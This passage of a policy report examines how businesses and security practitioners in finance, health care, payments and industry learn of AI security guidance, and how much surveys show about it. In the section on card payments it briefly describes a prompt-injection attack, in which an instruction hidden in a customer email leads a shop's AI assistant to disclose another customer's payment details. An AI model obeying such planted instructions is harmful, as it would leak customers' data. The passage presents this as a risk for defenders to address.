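Cyber Essentials also gives some evidence on incentives. The share of large businesses that require their suppliers to hold it rose from 10% to 26% in a year, and the share of small businesses that hold it rose from 5% to 12%. An interviewee at a small technology business was looking into the scheme "purely because clients are asking for it", and others needed it for affordable insurance, but the survey does not show that one increase caused the other. Customers would find it harder to require conformity with EN 304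 223 because ETSI has not finished the method for assessing it.

### Awareness among AI security firms

Awareness is much higher among firms that sell AI security services. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 50 of these firms and 200 software security firms between November 2025 and January 2026. Most respondents were directors or senior managers. Among the AI security firms, 92% had heard of the AI code and 86% had heard of EN 304 223, while 48% reported detailed knowledge of the code and 45% reported detailed knowledge of the standard.

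With only 50 firms, chance alone could shift these figures considerably. If the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for the 92% would run from about 81% to 97%. The two ends are the values of *p* that satisfy

|0.92 − *p*| = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50).

A result of 92% from a random sample of 50 is consistent with a true share anywhere from 81% to 97%. The difference between the code and the standard is about three firms, so it means little.

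However, the sample was not random, and the interval does not account for who chose to take part. DSIT promoted the survey in its own cyber security newsletter, and trade bodies received a letter of endorsement from a senior official. Firms that read DSIT's newsletter are more likely to know DSIT's code. Among respondents who knew the code, 56% had heard of it from DSIT and 53% from the NCSC (they could give more than one source).

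As a rough calculation, suppose all 50 respondents are among the 111 AI security firms that DSIT counts in the UK. Awareness among those firms would be 41% if none of the other 61 had heard of the code, and 96% if all of them had. The true figure is probably well above 41%, but the survey can't establish how far above.

DSIT also acknowledges that firms may give flattering answers when a survey is for the government. 45% of respondents claimed to know EN 304 223 in detail, although fieldwork began on 26 November 2025, before the standard's formal approval procedure ended on 8 December. Some may have meant the earlier ETSI specification, TS 104 223, which has much the same content, and others may have overstated what they knew.

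Firms that knew the documents rated how much influence they expected them to have on the design, development or marketing of their services, from 1 (none) to 10 (high). The average was 6.1 and the most common score was 5. High scorers often said that the documents confirmed what they already did. Middling scorers found them useful but not transformative, and some thought the wording too general to implement. Low scorers mentioned a lack of customer demand, or said they already followed OWASP or international standards. A few of the AI security firms cited their own limited awareness or understanding of the code, although Pye Tait asked only firms that said they knew it.

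### Why 92% and 1% can both be true

The 92% is the share of AI security firms that recognised the AI code when they heard its name, whereas the 1% is the share of ordinary businesses that mentioned the NCSC, an organisation, when an interviewer asked where they had sought advice. The two figures therefore differ in who was asked, how the question was put and what it was about. The table shows them with other results from the same two surveys.

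| Respondents | Document or body | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK businesses | NCSC | Sources of advice in the past year, mostly unprompted | 1% |
| UK businesses | Software Security Code | Heard of it, prompted | 22% |
| Software security firms | Software Security Code | Heard of it, prompted | 81% |
| Software security firms | Software Security Code | Refer to it in their work, unprompted | 48% |
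| AI security firms | AI Security Code | Heard of it, prompted | 92% |
| AI security firms | AI Security Code | Refer to it in their work, unprompted | 50% |
| AI security firms | EN 304 223 | Heard of it, prompted | 86% |
| AI security firms | EN 304 223 | Refer to it in their work, unprompted | 48% |

Both surveys asked about the software code, and recognition depended heavily on who answered. When researchers named it, 22% of businesses recognised it, compared with 81% of the firms that sell software security. The type of question also matters. Among AI security firms, 92% recognised the AI code, but 50% mentioned it unprompted when asked what they refer to in creating or selling services. Part of that gap reflects use rather than memory, since a firm may know the code well but work from OWASP instead.

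None of these surveys measured awareness of the AI code among ordinary businesses. The 92% figure describes a small group whose job is to know such documents, not industry as a whole. The 1% figure is not evidence that businesses don't know the AI code, because the survey question didn't mention it.

### Security firms as a channel

If businesses take advice mainly from consultants and providers, high awareness among those firms could make up for low awareness elsewhere, provided the knowledge reaches customers in some form. Half of the AI security firms refer to the AI code when creating or selling services, but only 16% said they refer to it during client engagement. Customers may buy a penetration test that follows the code without hearing of the code itself. They would be better protected, but a later survey would still count them as unaware.

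There are also only 111 AI security firms. The breaches survey implies that about 300,000 of the roughly 1.4 million UK businesses within its scope have adopted AI, or about 2,700 for each AI security firm. Most small businesses that use AI will instead ask their general IT provider, and neither survey asked these providers whether they know the AI code. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because communicating the code poorly to a few thousand IT providers could leave hundreds of thousands of their customers uninformed.

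Price may be another obstacle. DSIT concludes that because prices vary widely, cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for small developers. That conclusion is more convincing for software security than for AI security, where 35% of the services are free to the client but 37% cost £50,000 or more a year. A ten-person firm could probably afford only the free services, which may not include a serious test.

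AI security firms often attributed weak interest to clients who do not treat security as a priority or underestimate the chance of a breach. When Pye Tait asked what would encourage them to offer more services, 71% chose substantially higher client demand and 51% chose legislation. Some suggested buyers should require the code in procurement, or cyber insurers should set conditions. These firms would profit from such measures, so their support is not neutral evidence that the measures are needed. But their account of customers matches the 2024 survey, in which most businesses could not name a security feature they expected from AI companies. DSIT concludes that further efforts to raise awareness, create incentives or enforce the rules should focus on technology producers and their customers.

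### Frameworks and governance programmes

Trade surveys more often cover frameworks, which may be laws, standards or voluntary guidance. In February 2026, the professional association ISACA surveyed 681 people in Europe who work in fields such as IT audit, governance, cybersecurity and privacy. The EU AI Act was the most widely cited AI governance framework (45% of organisations), followed by NIST (26%). Another 26% of organisations followed no framework.

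The 26% without a framework is striking because many of these respondents govern or audit technology for a living. But an organisation can know a framework and decide not to follow it, so the figure measures use, not awareness. The results also cover AI governance as a whole. An organisation that follows the AI Act may have worked on transparency and human oversight without testing whether anyone can poison its model. "NIST" could also mean any of several documents. The AI Act's lead fits the view that people pay attention to legal duties, but the Act has also had far more publicity than any security standard.

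ISACA sells training and professional credentials, and its announcement of the survey recommends its own credential in AI risk as a way to close the gap. This gives ISACA a commercial reason to emphasise what organisations lack, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

The SANS Institute, which also sells security training, attributes nearly every problem reported in its 2026 survey to a shortage of skills. The survey's 14 sponsors include Google, Microsoft and several security vendors (SANS Institute, 2026). The survey mostly covers the use of AI for defence, but some questions concern how organisations govern AI.

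*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) compares the answers of 57 senior security leaders with those of 536 security and IT practitioners. In response to an identically worded question, half of the leaders said that their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley concludes that leaders believe in programmes that their staff cannot see, and called the 14-point gap "a perception problem" in comments to Cybersecurity Dive, reported by CIO Dive.

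If so, poor delivery inside organisations would help explain low awareness, because security staff can't learn which standards apply from a policy they have never seen. But the evidence is weak. The leaders and practitioners answered separately, and the results don't pair leaders with staff from the same organisation. Organisations with a chief information security officer may also be more likely to have a formal programme, which could explain the gap. The group of leaders is also small. Even if both groups were random samples, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about zero to 28 points.

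The leaders may also have used "formal" loosely. About 44% of them said their organisation was still in the early stages of writing AI governance policy, and some of these also said it had a formal programme. A better study would question managers and staff at the same organisations and ask to see the policy.

Fifty-four percent of the practitioners said that there are no established frameworks for auditing AI, about the same share as in 2025. They were partly right, since ETSI's assessment method is unfinished. But auditors could already use ISO/IEC 42001, so some respondents either did not know about it or did not think it went far enough, and the survey had no question to distinguish the two.

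The SANS survey also offers some evidence on whether practitioners lack experience of attacks. Given a list of techniques, 42% of respondents said they had observed or experienced adversarial attacks on AI models. In the academic survey by Grosse and colleagues, only five of 139 practitioners described an attack on machine learning. Attacks have probably become more common since 2022, but the SANS question also let people tick a box without describing an incident, and some may have counted attacks they had only seen in a demonstration. The other techniques on the list, such as phishing and deepfakes, use AI against people or networks, so the survey's headline figure of 78% for AI-enabled attacks is a poor measure of attacks on AI systems.

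Many practitioners also seem to leave AI security to the vendor. In the SANS survey, 69% of organisations assess the AI risks of outside suppliers, but 47% of those also trust vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27% in 2025. Bromiley suspects many of the assessments are form-filling. A questionnaire can still be useful if the buyer knows what to ask, but a buyer who has not read the AI code may not know to request the developer's security test results.

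## How practitioners in finance, health care and industry learn of good practice

People in banks, hospitals and factories hear about AI security in different ways, but national surveys group them together. A financial supervisor can write directly to a bank's security chief. A medical device maker usually has to satisfy an outside reviewer before it can sell its product, while an engineer at a water company may first encounter AI as a new feature in a pump controller. Comparing these sectors can help show whether awareness is low more because guidance is poorly delivered or because incentives are weak.

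| Sector | Who issues advice relevant to AI security | Who has to act on it | What can force attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking and insurance | Supervisors, information-sharing centres | Security officers, model risk teams | Licence, audit |
| Card payments | PCI Security Standards Council | Shops, payment processors | Contract with a bank or card company |
| Medical devices | US and EU regulators | Manufacturers | Product approval |
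| Hospitals | Device makers, health authorities, cyber agencies | Purchasing, clinical engineering and IT staff | Mostly the purchase contract |
| Industrial control and energy | IEC, NIST, cyber agencies, equipment suppliers | Plant engineers, security staff | Sector regulation, purchase contract |

### Banks and their supervisors

Financial supervisors license the firms they oversee, so they know whom to contact. In October 2024 the New York State Department of Financial Services addressed a letter on AI to executives and security staff at all the firms it regulates. The letter added no requirements but explained how the state's existing cybersecurity rules apply to AI. Two of the four risks it described came from attackers who use AI, and the other two concerned the data and suppliers that a firm's own AI depends on. The rules require a firm's top executive and its chief information security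 officer to sign a statement each year on whether the firm complied, so both have a personal reason to learn what the department expects.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to test their systems and to write security terms into contracts with technology suppliers. These requirements cover an AI fraud detector because it is software. But DORA does not list attacks on AI, so a security officer could know it thoroughly without having heard of evasion attacks.

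Banks also answer to supervisors for their models. Since May 2024 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected banks that calculate their capital with internal models to keep an inventory of all their models and have independent staff validate them. Such rules exist mainly because a faulty model can lose a bank money. The inventory and the validators would both help with a security evaluation, but validators who check a model for errors will not necessarily consider how someone might attack it.

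Banks can also learn from one another through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a membership body for a single sector. A member that suffers an attack reports it, and the centre warns the others, usually without naming the victim. The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, published papers on AI in February 2024, including one on attacks on AI systems and one to help firms assess suppliers of generative AI. Sharing reports of real attacks on AI seems less developed, since NIST lists incident information sharing among the areas for future work from its 2026 workshop.

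### What auditors ask about a bank's AI

Karaosman, Rizvani and Pekaric (2026), in *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance*, studied how banks use AI for threat intelligence, the collection and analysis of information about attackers. In February and March 2025 they interviewed four security managers and officers at banks and two consultants who advise banks. They then sent out a questionnaire and received 14 replies, eight of them from people in finance.

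The study examined AI as a defensive tool, so its figures on how often people use AI have little bearing on the security of AI systems. But a threat intelligence tool is also an AI system that someone could attack, and the interviews show how banks adopt such tools and who checks them.

One consultant said that clients often adopted AI features because vendors included them in existing products, not because the clients had a plan for them. Many of the features stayed switched off or never left a test environment. If nobody chose a feature, probably nobody wrote a threat model for it either. Karaosman and colleagues recommend disabling unused AI features by default, because each one adds to what attackers can reach.

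Most of the auditors' questions about AI that interviewees described were about explanations. One security officer said that auditors would not accept a conclusion unless the bank could explain how the system had reached it. About 92% of those who answered a survey question on regulators' demands for explainability were at least somewhat concerned (the percentages imply 11 of 12 people). Checks on the security of the AI itself were less common. One participant complained that staff are not told when a tool was last retrained or how its performance is measured, and Karaosman and colleagues found little adversarial testing or monitoring.

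This largely fits the incentive explanation. Staff at these banks thought hard about explainability because an audit depended on it, but that pressure did not lead them to test whether an attacker could poison the model. If auditors also asked for adversarial test results, banks would have a reason to learn how to run the tests.

Five of the 14 survey respondents said they had encountered attacks such as evasion or poisoning, and another eight knew of them. (The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 28.6%, or four people, but its results section gives 35.7%.) In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, a far smaller share of respondents described an attack on machine learning, but the two results are hard to compare. Most respondents in the newer study held senior security jobs, some worked outside finance, and they only had to choose an answer, not describe an attack. People interested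 in AI were also more likely to volunteer. The study does not report how many participants knew an AI security standard, so it cannot show that banks know such standards better than other businesses do.

Training may do little to spread good practice in this sector. Interviewees found it hard to teach existing analysts machine learning and nearly impossible to hire people who knew both fields. As a result, they depended on outside vendors. A bank in that position can hardly judge whether a vendor's account of its own security is complete.

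### Card payments

The major card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which sets security standards for businesses that take cards. Banks and card companies impose its main standard, PCI DSS, by contract rather than by law, and a business that fails to comply risks penalties or losing the ability to take cards.

In October 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) published its guidance *Security Considerations for AI Systems*. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the council wants organisations to decide what an AI system is for, and what it may access, before they choose or deploy one. The council also wants them to keep an inventory of models, versions and integrations, and to have a named person accept responsibility for the system's output. They should run adversarial tests on the safeguards before they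 test the system's ordinary functions extensively.

The council also advises against combining access to sensitive data, a way to communicate externally and unrestricted input from untrusted sources in one AI system. A shop's email assistant could easily have all three if it reads customers' messages, looks up their payment details and writes replies. An attacker could then hide an instruction in a message and receive another customer's payment details in the reply. The council recommends dividing the work among agents with different permissions, so that the agent that reads the message cannot open the payment records.

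All this is advice, and existing PCI requirements take precedence over it. The council's earlier *AI Principles Securing the Use of AI in Payment Environments* were also "guidance only". An assessor who finds an AI agent handling card numbers will therefore check it against the ordinary requirements, such as those on access control, and may never ask whether anyone has tested the agent for prompt injection.

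The council can still use a channel that already works, since shops have to deal with PCI DSS anyway and assessors and community meetings can introduce AI alongside it. Mawby's slide deck on the council's website, *Let's Talk About That AI and ML Elephant in The Room*, explains what AI and machine learning are before turning to the familiar PCI DSS requirements. An audience that needs those definitions would probably get little from the 72 provisions of EN 304 223.

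The guidance is only two months old, so the best evidence on this channel concerns PCI DSS itself. In DSIT's 2024 survey, more businesses followed PCI DSS than any of the voluntary standards listed. This fits the incentive explanation, but fits the delivery explanation almost as well, because shops learn of PCI DSS from the same contract that obliges them to follow it.

### Approval of medical devices

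Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required makers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to include security evidence in their applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain secure development processes, and supply a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this material.

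The law applies to AI-enabled devices as it does to other software and does not mention attacks on models. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft among the threats that makers of these devices should consider. FDA guidance is not binding, but an applicant who ignores it can expect questions from reviewers. A company that wants to sell a program for detecting tumours in scans therefore has a commercial reason to learn about data poisoning, even if no customer has mentioned it.

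The FDA has not settled what it expects of devices with generative AI. In August 2026, it issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026). Until the agency finishes that work, a maker of such a device can know every relevant document and still be unsure what evidence will satisfy a reviewer.

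In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. An independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence for most software that supports diagnosis or treatment. The EU's advisory group on medical devices published cybersecurity guidance in 2019, several years before the first government guidelines on AI security. A maker has to work out what "state of the art" means for a model, and may look to newer documents such as EN 304 223.

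Approval is a stronger mechanism than a newsletter or a voluntary code, because an applicant who misses the guidance cannot sell the product. Most staff who prepare applications therefore probably know the guidance, but that knowledge may not reach everyone else in the company. A regulatory specialist could read the guidance, turn it into a list of tasks and give these to the engineers who train the model. The engineers might then test for poisoning without knowing which document the test came from.

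### What reaches the hospital

Most hospitals buy AI rather than build it, so they get much of their security information from manufacturers. EU law requires a device's instructions to state the minimum IT security measures the device needs. US hospitals often ask for a standard form, the *Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security*, in which the manufacturer describes the device's security features. The 2019 edition of the form predates all the government guidelines on AI security. Hospitals can learn from a completed form how a diagnostic tool controls access, but not how often an altered scan would make the tool give a wrong result.

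The information also has to reach the right person. A purchasing officer may collect the form, a clinical engineer may install the tool, and the IT department may connect it to the network. Under the UK's AI code, the hospital should test the tool before deployment, but each of these people could reasonably assume that regulatory approval had already covered that. The approval was based on evidence about the product and could not account for every hospital's network or for who can upload images to the tool.

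Some AI in hospitals bypasses this channel. An assistant that drafts appointment letters is not normally a medical device, so no device regulator reviews it, yet it may read patients' emails and be open to prompt injection. Some large teaching hospitals also develop their own clinical models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate US framework for these models, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated. A hospital that builds a model becomes a developer under the UK code, with duties that its purchasing staff would never have come across.

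The studies and surveys of practitioners do not show how much hospital staff know about AI security standards. To find out, researchers would need to question purchasing, engineering and IT staff at the same hospitals and ask to see what the manufacturer sent them.

### Industrial control and energy

Factories, water companies and power stations run on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Security staff there have had their own guidance for years, including IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial automation developed with the International Society of Automation (ISA). The series has separate parts for plant owners, service providers and equipment suppliers, and its four security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers. Owners can require a certified product or development process in a contract, so suppliers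 can learn of the series from their customers.

NIST's SP 800-82 is a free guide to the same subject. NIST reports more than three million downloads since 2006, which shows wide reach, although some people will have downloaded several editions without reading any. NIST published the draft fourth revision, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), on 21 September and took comments until 30 November. Its list of updates includes new material on water systems, freight rail and network monitoring but nothing on AI. But the draft follows the structure of the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, so a plant could use it with NIST's Cyber AI Profile once the profile is final.

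For AI in particular, the main official guide is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, produced by nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and ASD's ACSC. The agencies acknowledge a "Lack of OT-Oriented AI Standards" and say that existing AI standards mostly suit office IT. They direct readers instead to three ETSI documents, including TS 104 223, the specification that became EN 304 223. An engineer who concluded that there was no AI security standard written for control systems would therefore have been right, which supports the explanation that no usable document exists.

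#### Why AI arrives with the equipment

Plant engineers seldom train models. Many industrial systems stay in service for decades, and an engineer cannot casually replace the software in a controller that keeps a process safe. Plants are therefore likely to get AI when they buy new equipment or when a supplier updates existing equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work.

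A water company might buy pump controllers with a built-in model that predicts failures. Its engineer did not collect the training data, may not know where the model runs and cannot do white-box testing, so the most useful security document may be the purchase contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to make suppliers disclose a product's AI features, the models' supply chain, and any sign that the AI can give improper advice. They also advise owners to limit the supplier's use of their data, ask whether the product can work without constant internet access, and keep the ability to turn AI features off.

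Many owners are in a weak position to negotiate with suppliers. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a SANS Institute survey of almost 700 IT and security professionals. Only 20% had a fully functional programme for managing risks from suppliers and other third parties, and 58% said they would have to shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared. A customer this dependent on one supplier has little leverage to insist on disclosure, even if its engineers know the agencies' advice well.

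Demand for AI in these plants is growing. SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024) described the use of AI in industrial control as largely experimental. Muncaster reports that by 2026 a third of survey respondents were deploying AI or automation tools to cover possible staff shortages. The two surveys asked different questions, so they do not show how fast demand is growing.

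CISA and ASD's ACSC also want plants to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports from the same SANS survey that 15% of practitioners thought they could safely run their critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours, while 40% did not know. In a separate, smaller sample of security leaders, everyone expected to keep operating through a complete compromise of office IT systems. A leader may approve an AI system assuming that operators can take over, without having asked them.

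### Comparing the channels

Regulators can inform practitioners most directly, but they reach only the organisations they regulate and can be slow to address AI. Suppliers reach everyone who buys their equipment and know the product best, but they also have something to sell. For example, Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* introduces plant operators to the ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in 2026, and relates them to inventory, anomaly detection and visibility, which Nozomi's products provide. It helps readers by telling them that the guidance exists, but may leave them thinking that buying a monitoring tool is the main way to follow it. The practices are for highly capable agents, which few water companies train or test.

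*State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 industrial professionals, has the best figures on the different channels. Of those surveyed, 67% used threat intelligence. Among their programmes, 79% drew on vendors, 77% on government and other public reports, and 72% on peers or ISACs. These sources cover threats to control systems, and the survey did not ask where people learn about AI security. Still, government and peer channels appear to reach almost as many of these organisations as vendors do, so agencies could also use them to distribute AI guidance.

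Christopher warns that organisations that rely on ISACs may overestimate how many of their peers supply the reports. Only 22% of respondents actively contributed information to an ISAC, while 34% mainly consumed it. If few members recognise a poisoned model, the rest will hear of few cases and may conclude that poisoning is rare.

During an incident, people are even more likely to turn to outsiders. The *SANS ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey* (2023) found that 43% of industrial organisations would consult a security provider and 25% their own industrial security team. If a plant consulted a provider about an attack on its AI, its response would depend on what the provider knows, as with small businesses and their IT providers.

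Professional certificates can reach people whom no regulator contacts. Candidates have to learn the syllabus, and many certificates require continuing education, so issuers can introduce new subjects to existing holders too. Security Magazine reported that 83% of respondents to an older SANS survey had a professional control-system certification. The share across the whole industry is probably lower, because SANS trains people for such certificates and its survey is likely to attract its own students. Many holders will have qualified before any syllabus covered AI security.

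Newer certificates tend to serve people who already work in security. In 2025, ISACA launched one in AI security management for people who already hold an established certificate in security management or general security. A bank's security officer might well take it, but a data scientist would first need one of those certificates. The participants in the study by Mink and colleagues would probably not have earned one unless a project or client required it.

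In-house training can spread good practice further, if the right people attend. Zorz reports that security leaders required office IT security staff to take part in 83% of their industrial incident exercises, but required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators in only 58%. The latter group would have to notice if a failure prediction made no sense. ISA and an industry coalition announced a partnership in August 2026 that will include work to raise awareness of OT security risks (Automation World's *ISA, OTCC Partner To Advance OT Cybersecurity* (2026)), but it is too early to judge whether this work will reach plant staff.

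### Do requirements raise awareness?

Christopher's survey comes closest to comparing organisations with and without legal duties. Of the respondents, 58% had at least one site under mandatory cybersecurity rules. Overall, 57% had an incident response plan specifically for industrial systems, compared with 70% of regulated organisations that also used threat intelligence. The difference is consistent with both explanations, because regulation gives an organisation a reason to plan and threat intelligence helps it decide what to plan for. Separating the two effects would require figures for organisations with only regulation, only threat intelligence, and neither.

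Among respondents with incident response plans, nearly 80% had updated them in 2025. Apart from internal changes, the two main reasons were threat intelligence (41%) and regulatory changes or audit feedback (40%). New rules and audit findings seem to prompt action about as often as news of a threat does.

Christopher also reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety risks. This is not strong evidence for regulation, because the number of cases is small. If all 330 respondents answered, the 22% with an incident are about 73 organisations. Some 13% of incidents (about nine) caused financial loss or data compromise, and 8% (about six) put safety or reliability at risk. A few cases in either group could remove the difference, and regulated sites may also have larger budgets.

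These figures suggest that organisations with a legal duty are somewhat more likely to have the plans it requires, but they do not measure whether people know AI security guidance. The interviews in finance suggest a similar pattern for audits, and the popularity of PCI DSS suggests one for contracts. In each case, people attend to what the regulator, auditor or customer checks, and so far few regulators, auditors or customers check whether an AI system resists attack.

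Researchers could test this properly in medical devices and card payments. Some companies sell both medical devices, which need approval, and wellness apps, which usually do not. If both teams receive the same internal circulars but the device team knows more about attacks on AI, the approval requirement is the more likely cause. In payments, researchers could ask a sample of shops and processors now whether they know the council's advice on adversarial testing, and ask the same firms again if the council ever makes that advice a requirement.

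## Whether knowing the guidance changes what people do

In the UK breaches survey, 46% of the businesses that recognised a piece of government guidance had done nothing about it. Some of them may already have been following it. A survey can't show what the businesses that did act would have done if they had never heard of the guidance, so measuring its effect takes an experiment in which the researcher decides who gets which information. The best experiments so far concern ordinary software.

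### Which documents developers may use

*How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 54 Android developers, 89% of them students. Each had four tasks to complete in a half-finished app, such as storing a user's login and password on the phone. The researchers assigned the developers in turn to four groups. One group could read only the official Android documentation, and another only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. A third had two books, and the fourth could use anything. Every source contained a secure solution to every task, and the instructions did not mention security.

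| Permitted source | Tasks set | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 52 | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Stack Overflow | 52 | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Two books | 56 | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Free choice | 56 | 29 | 19 | 66% |

(The reported percentages imply the number of tasks set.) The first two groups wrote the same number of secure working solutions, but the Stack Overflow group also wrote 17 working but insecure ones, compared with three in the other group. Stack Overflow would therefore look better if only working solutions were counted. The book group did well on both functionality and security, which suggests that secure advice need not slow people down, though the groups were small.

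The official documentation probably worked because people copied whatever example they found, and the official examples were safer. It did not seem to work by making people think about security. Participants said nothing about security while working on 79% of the tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they considered it.

Everyone who was free to choose their sources opened the official documentation, and most of the pages they visited were official, but their results still looked more like those of the Stack Overflow group. As time ran out, they often pasted in code from Stack Overflow. Knowing where to find the official advice, and even reading it, did not help much when a quicker answer was available.

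### Telling developers what to do

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) began a series of experiments on whether developers protect passwords without being told to. The researchers asked computer science students to program the registration page of a social network. They told half of them that the study was about the usability of programming tools, and told the other half to store the passwords securely. Half of the students used Spring, a framework with secure password storage that a developer can switch on. The rest used a framework in which they had to build the protection themselves.

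In the 2018 extension, Naiakshina and colleagues found that 14 of the 20 students who were told to store passwords securely attempted a secure solution, compared with two of the 20 who were not. The gap is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 36 to 84, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even in such a small study. These figures count attempts, which do not always succeed.

One sentence in the task description made this difference without teaching anyone how to store a password. Many of the students could evidently remember or look up enough to try, but didn't until they were asked. The six who received the instruction and still made no attempt may have lacked the knowledge.

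About half of the 20 uninstructed students had Spring, and at most two of those roughly ten used its built-in password protection. A safeguard that developers have to switch on does little for those who are not thinking about security. A framework that protects passwords by default might do better, but the experiment did not include one.

Students might ignore security because they know that nobody will use their code. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by hiring freelancers online for a similar job. The freelancers also mostly failed to store passwords securely unless told to. Naiakshina's thesis, *Don't Blame Developers!*, adds developers employed by companies, who did better than the other groups, but telling them to store passwords securely still made a difference.

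Developers can now pass such an instruction to an AI coding tool. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) compares 400 web applications that two such tools generated with or without a fixed paragraph of security requirements based on OWASP's advice. The paragraph reduced the number of reported security problems by about a third with both tools. However, it left the tools to choose extra software packages for the security features, and these packages can have flaws that do not appear in the generated code. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) likewise reports that GitHub's Copilot is more likely to produce secure code when the request contains specific security instructions.

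Someone still has to write the instruction, and even experienced developers may not. Only two participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* noticed security problems not mentioned in the task. They differed in seniority, and only one belonged to the generation that started out with AI tools. Which areas of security developers knew and whether they habitually asked the assistant about security seemed to matter more.

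A company could put the paragraph in its tools' configuration files instead of relying on each developer's habits. Everyone's code might then improve even if only one employee had read OWASP's guidance.

### Cyber Essentials and its insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is the closest example of a baseline security standard with data on outcomes. It requires firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt updates. An organisation assesses itself, and a certification body verifies the answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

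The controls themselves look effective. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a 2015 analysis in which the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. A 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms found 137 vulnerabilities, of which the controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated another 29%. But these results apply only to firms that have the controls in place, and it is harder to tell whether the scheme causes firms to adopt them.

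The UK government's main evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. In 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, gives a newer figure of 92% from the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a speech for the anniversary, the minister cited the 92% figure and said the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

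The 92% difference in claims can't show that certification prevents them, because careful firms may be the ones that certify. Suppose that careful firms make one claim a year per 100 firms, careless firms make nine, and certification has no effect. If all the certified firms are careful, and so are half of the uncertified ones, there will be one claim per 100 certified firms and five per 100 uncertified firms. Certified firms would then make 80% fewer claims, although certification prevented none. For selection alone to produce a 92% difference in this example, careless firms would have to make about 24 claims per 100. That would be very strong selection, so the controls probably prevent some claims, but the claims data cannot show how many.

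The evaluation shows signs of selection bias. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate and 516 that never had. The first group was asked how likely they would have been to adopt each type of control without certification, and their average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. The firm warns that these organisations may have been predisposed to good security, or may have rated themselves too highly. It could not match the two groups in detail, and it chose not to follow organisations from before certification to after, partly because that would have taken too long.

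Self-reports do not settle whether knowing the guidance changes what people do. Among certificate holders, 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks, but organisations without a certificate rated their own understanding and confidence about as highly. The minister also said that organisations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers, but in the evaluation published that day, only 8% of those who answered the question had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% could not tell.

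The insurer may already have the data for a better comparison. Among certificate holders, 35% first certified mainly because government contracts required it, so they did not certify simply because they were careful. If these firms' claims fell after they certified, and those of similar firms without such contracts did not, the scheme would be the likely cause.

Even a real effect might not extend to every organisation. *Mind the security gap* (Cooper, 2023) surveyed large organisations and examined the scheme's questions and tests to find out whether applying the scheme at scale could allow a low-skill attack.

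The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) comes closer to before-and-after evidence because it interviews the same medium and large businesses and larger charities more than once. Organisations that had suffered an incident with real consequences by the first interview were more likely to have improved their adherence to the five Cyber Essentials controls by the second. Those with only minor incidents showed no clear change. News of attacks on others often led to extra checks or funding, but greater awareness did not always lead to action because some organisations decided their systems were secure enough.

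This supports the explanation that practitioners pay little attention to security because they have little experience of attacks. It is not conclusive, since the organisations that suffered harm may have started with weaker controls and so had more room to improve.

### Training and aids for AI security

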